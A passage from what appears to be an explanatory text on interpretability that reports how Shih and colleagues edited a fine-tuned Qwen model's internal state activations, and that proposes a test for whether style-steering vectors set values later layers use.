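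Shih and colleagues show that control can meet that demand. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its current state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves, so the model had to keep track of it. They then edited the activation at one written state to represent a different state, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent after comparable random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. The edit had replaced a value that the model then used according to the rules of the task.

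On the 80 per cent version, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases. But its cosine similarity with the edit was only 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the directions that held the state. The results alone might not have shown that it was a different kind of intervention.

A similar test could be run for style. A prompt could tell the model to sign a letter "Tom" if the letter so far is formal and "Thomas Reed" if it is casual. Researchers could then add a formality vector to the model's activations on a letter whose wording is neither. If the vector sets a value that later layers use as the letter's formality, the model should follow the rule and sign "Tom". If the vector only makes formal words more likely, the model should sign "Thomas Reed". Shih and colleagues tried something like this with their word tasks by changing which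 label counted as the correct answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed attached to the old words.
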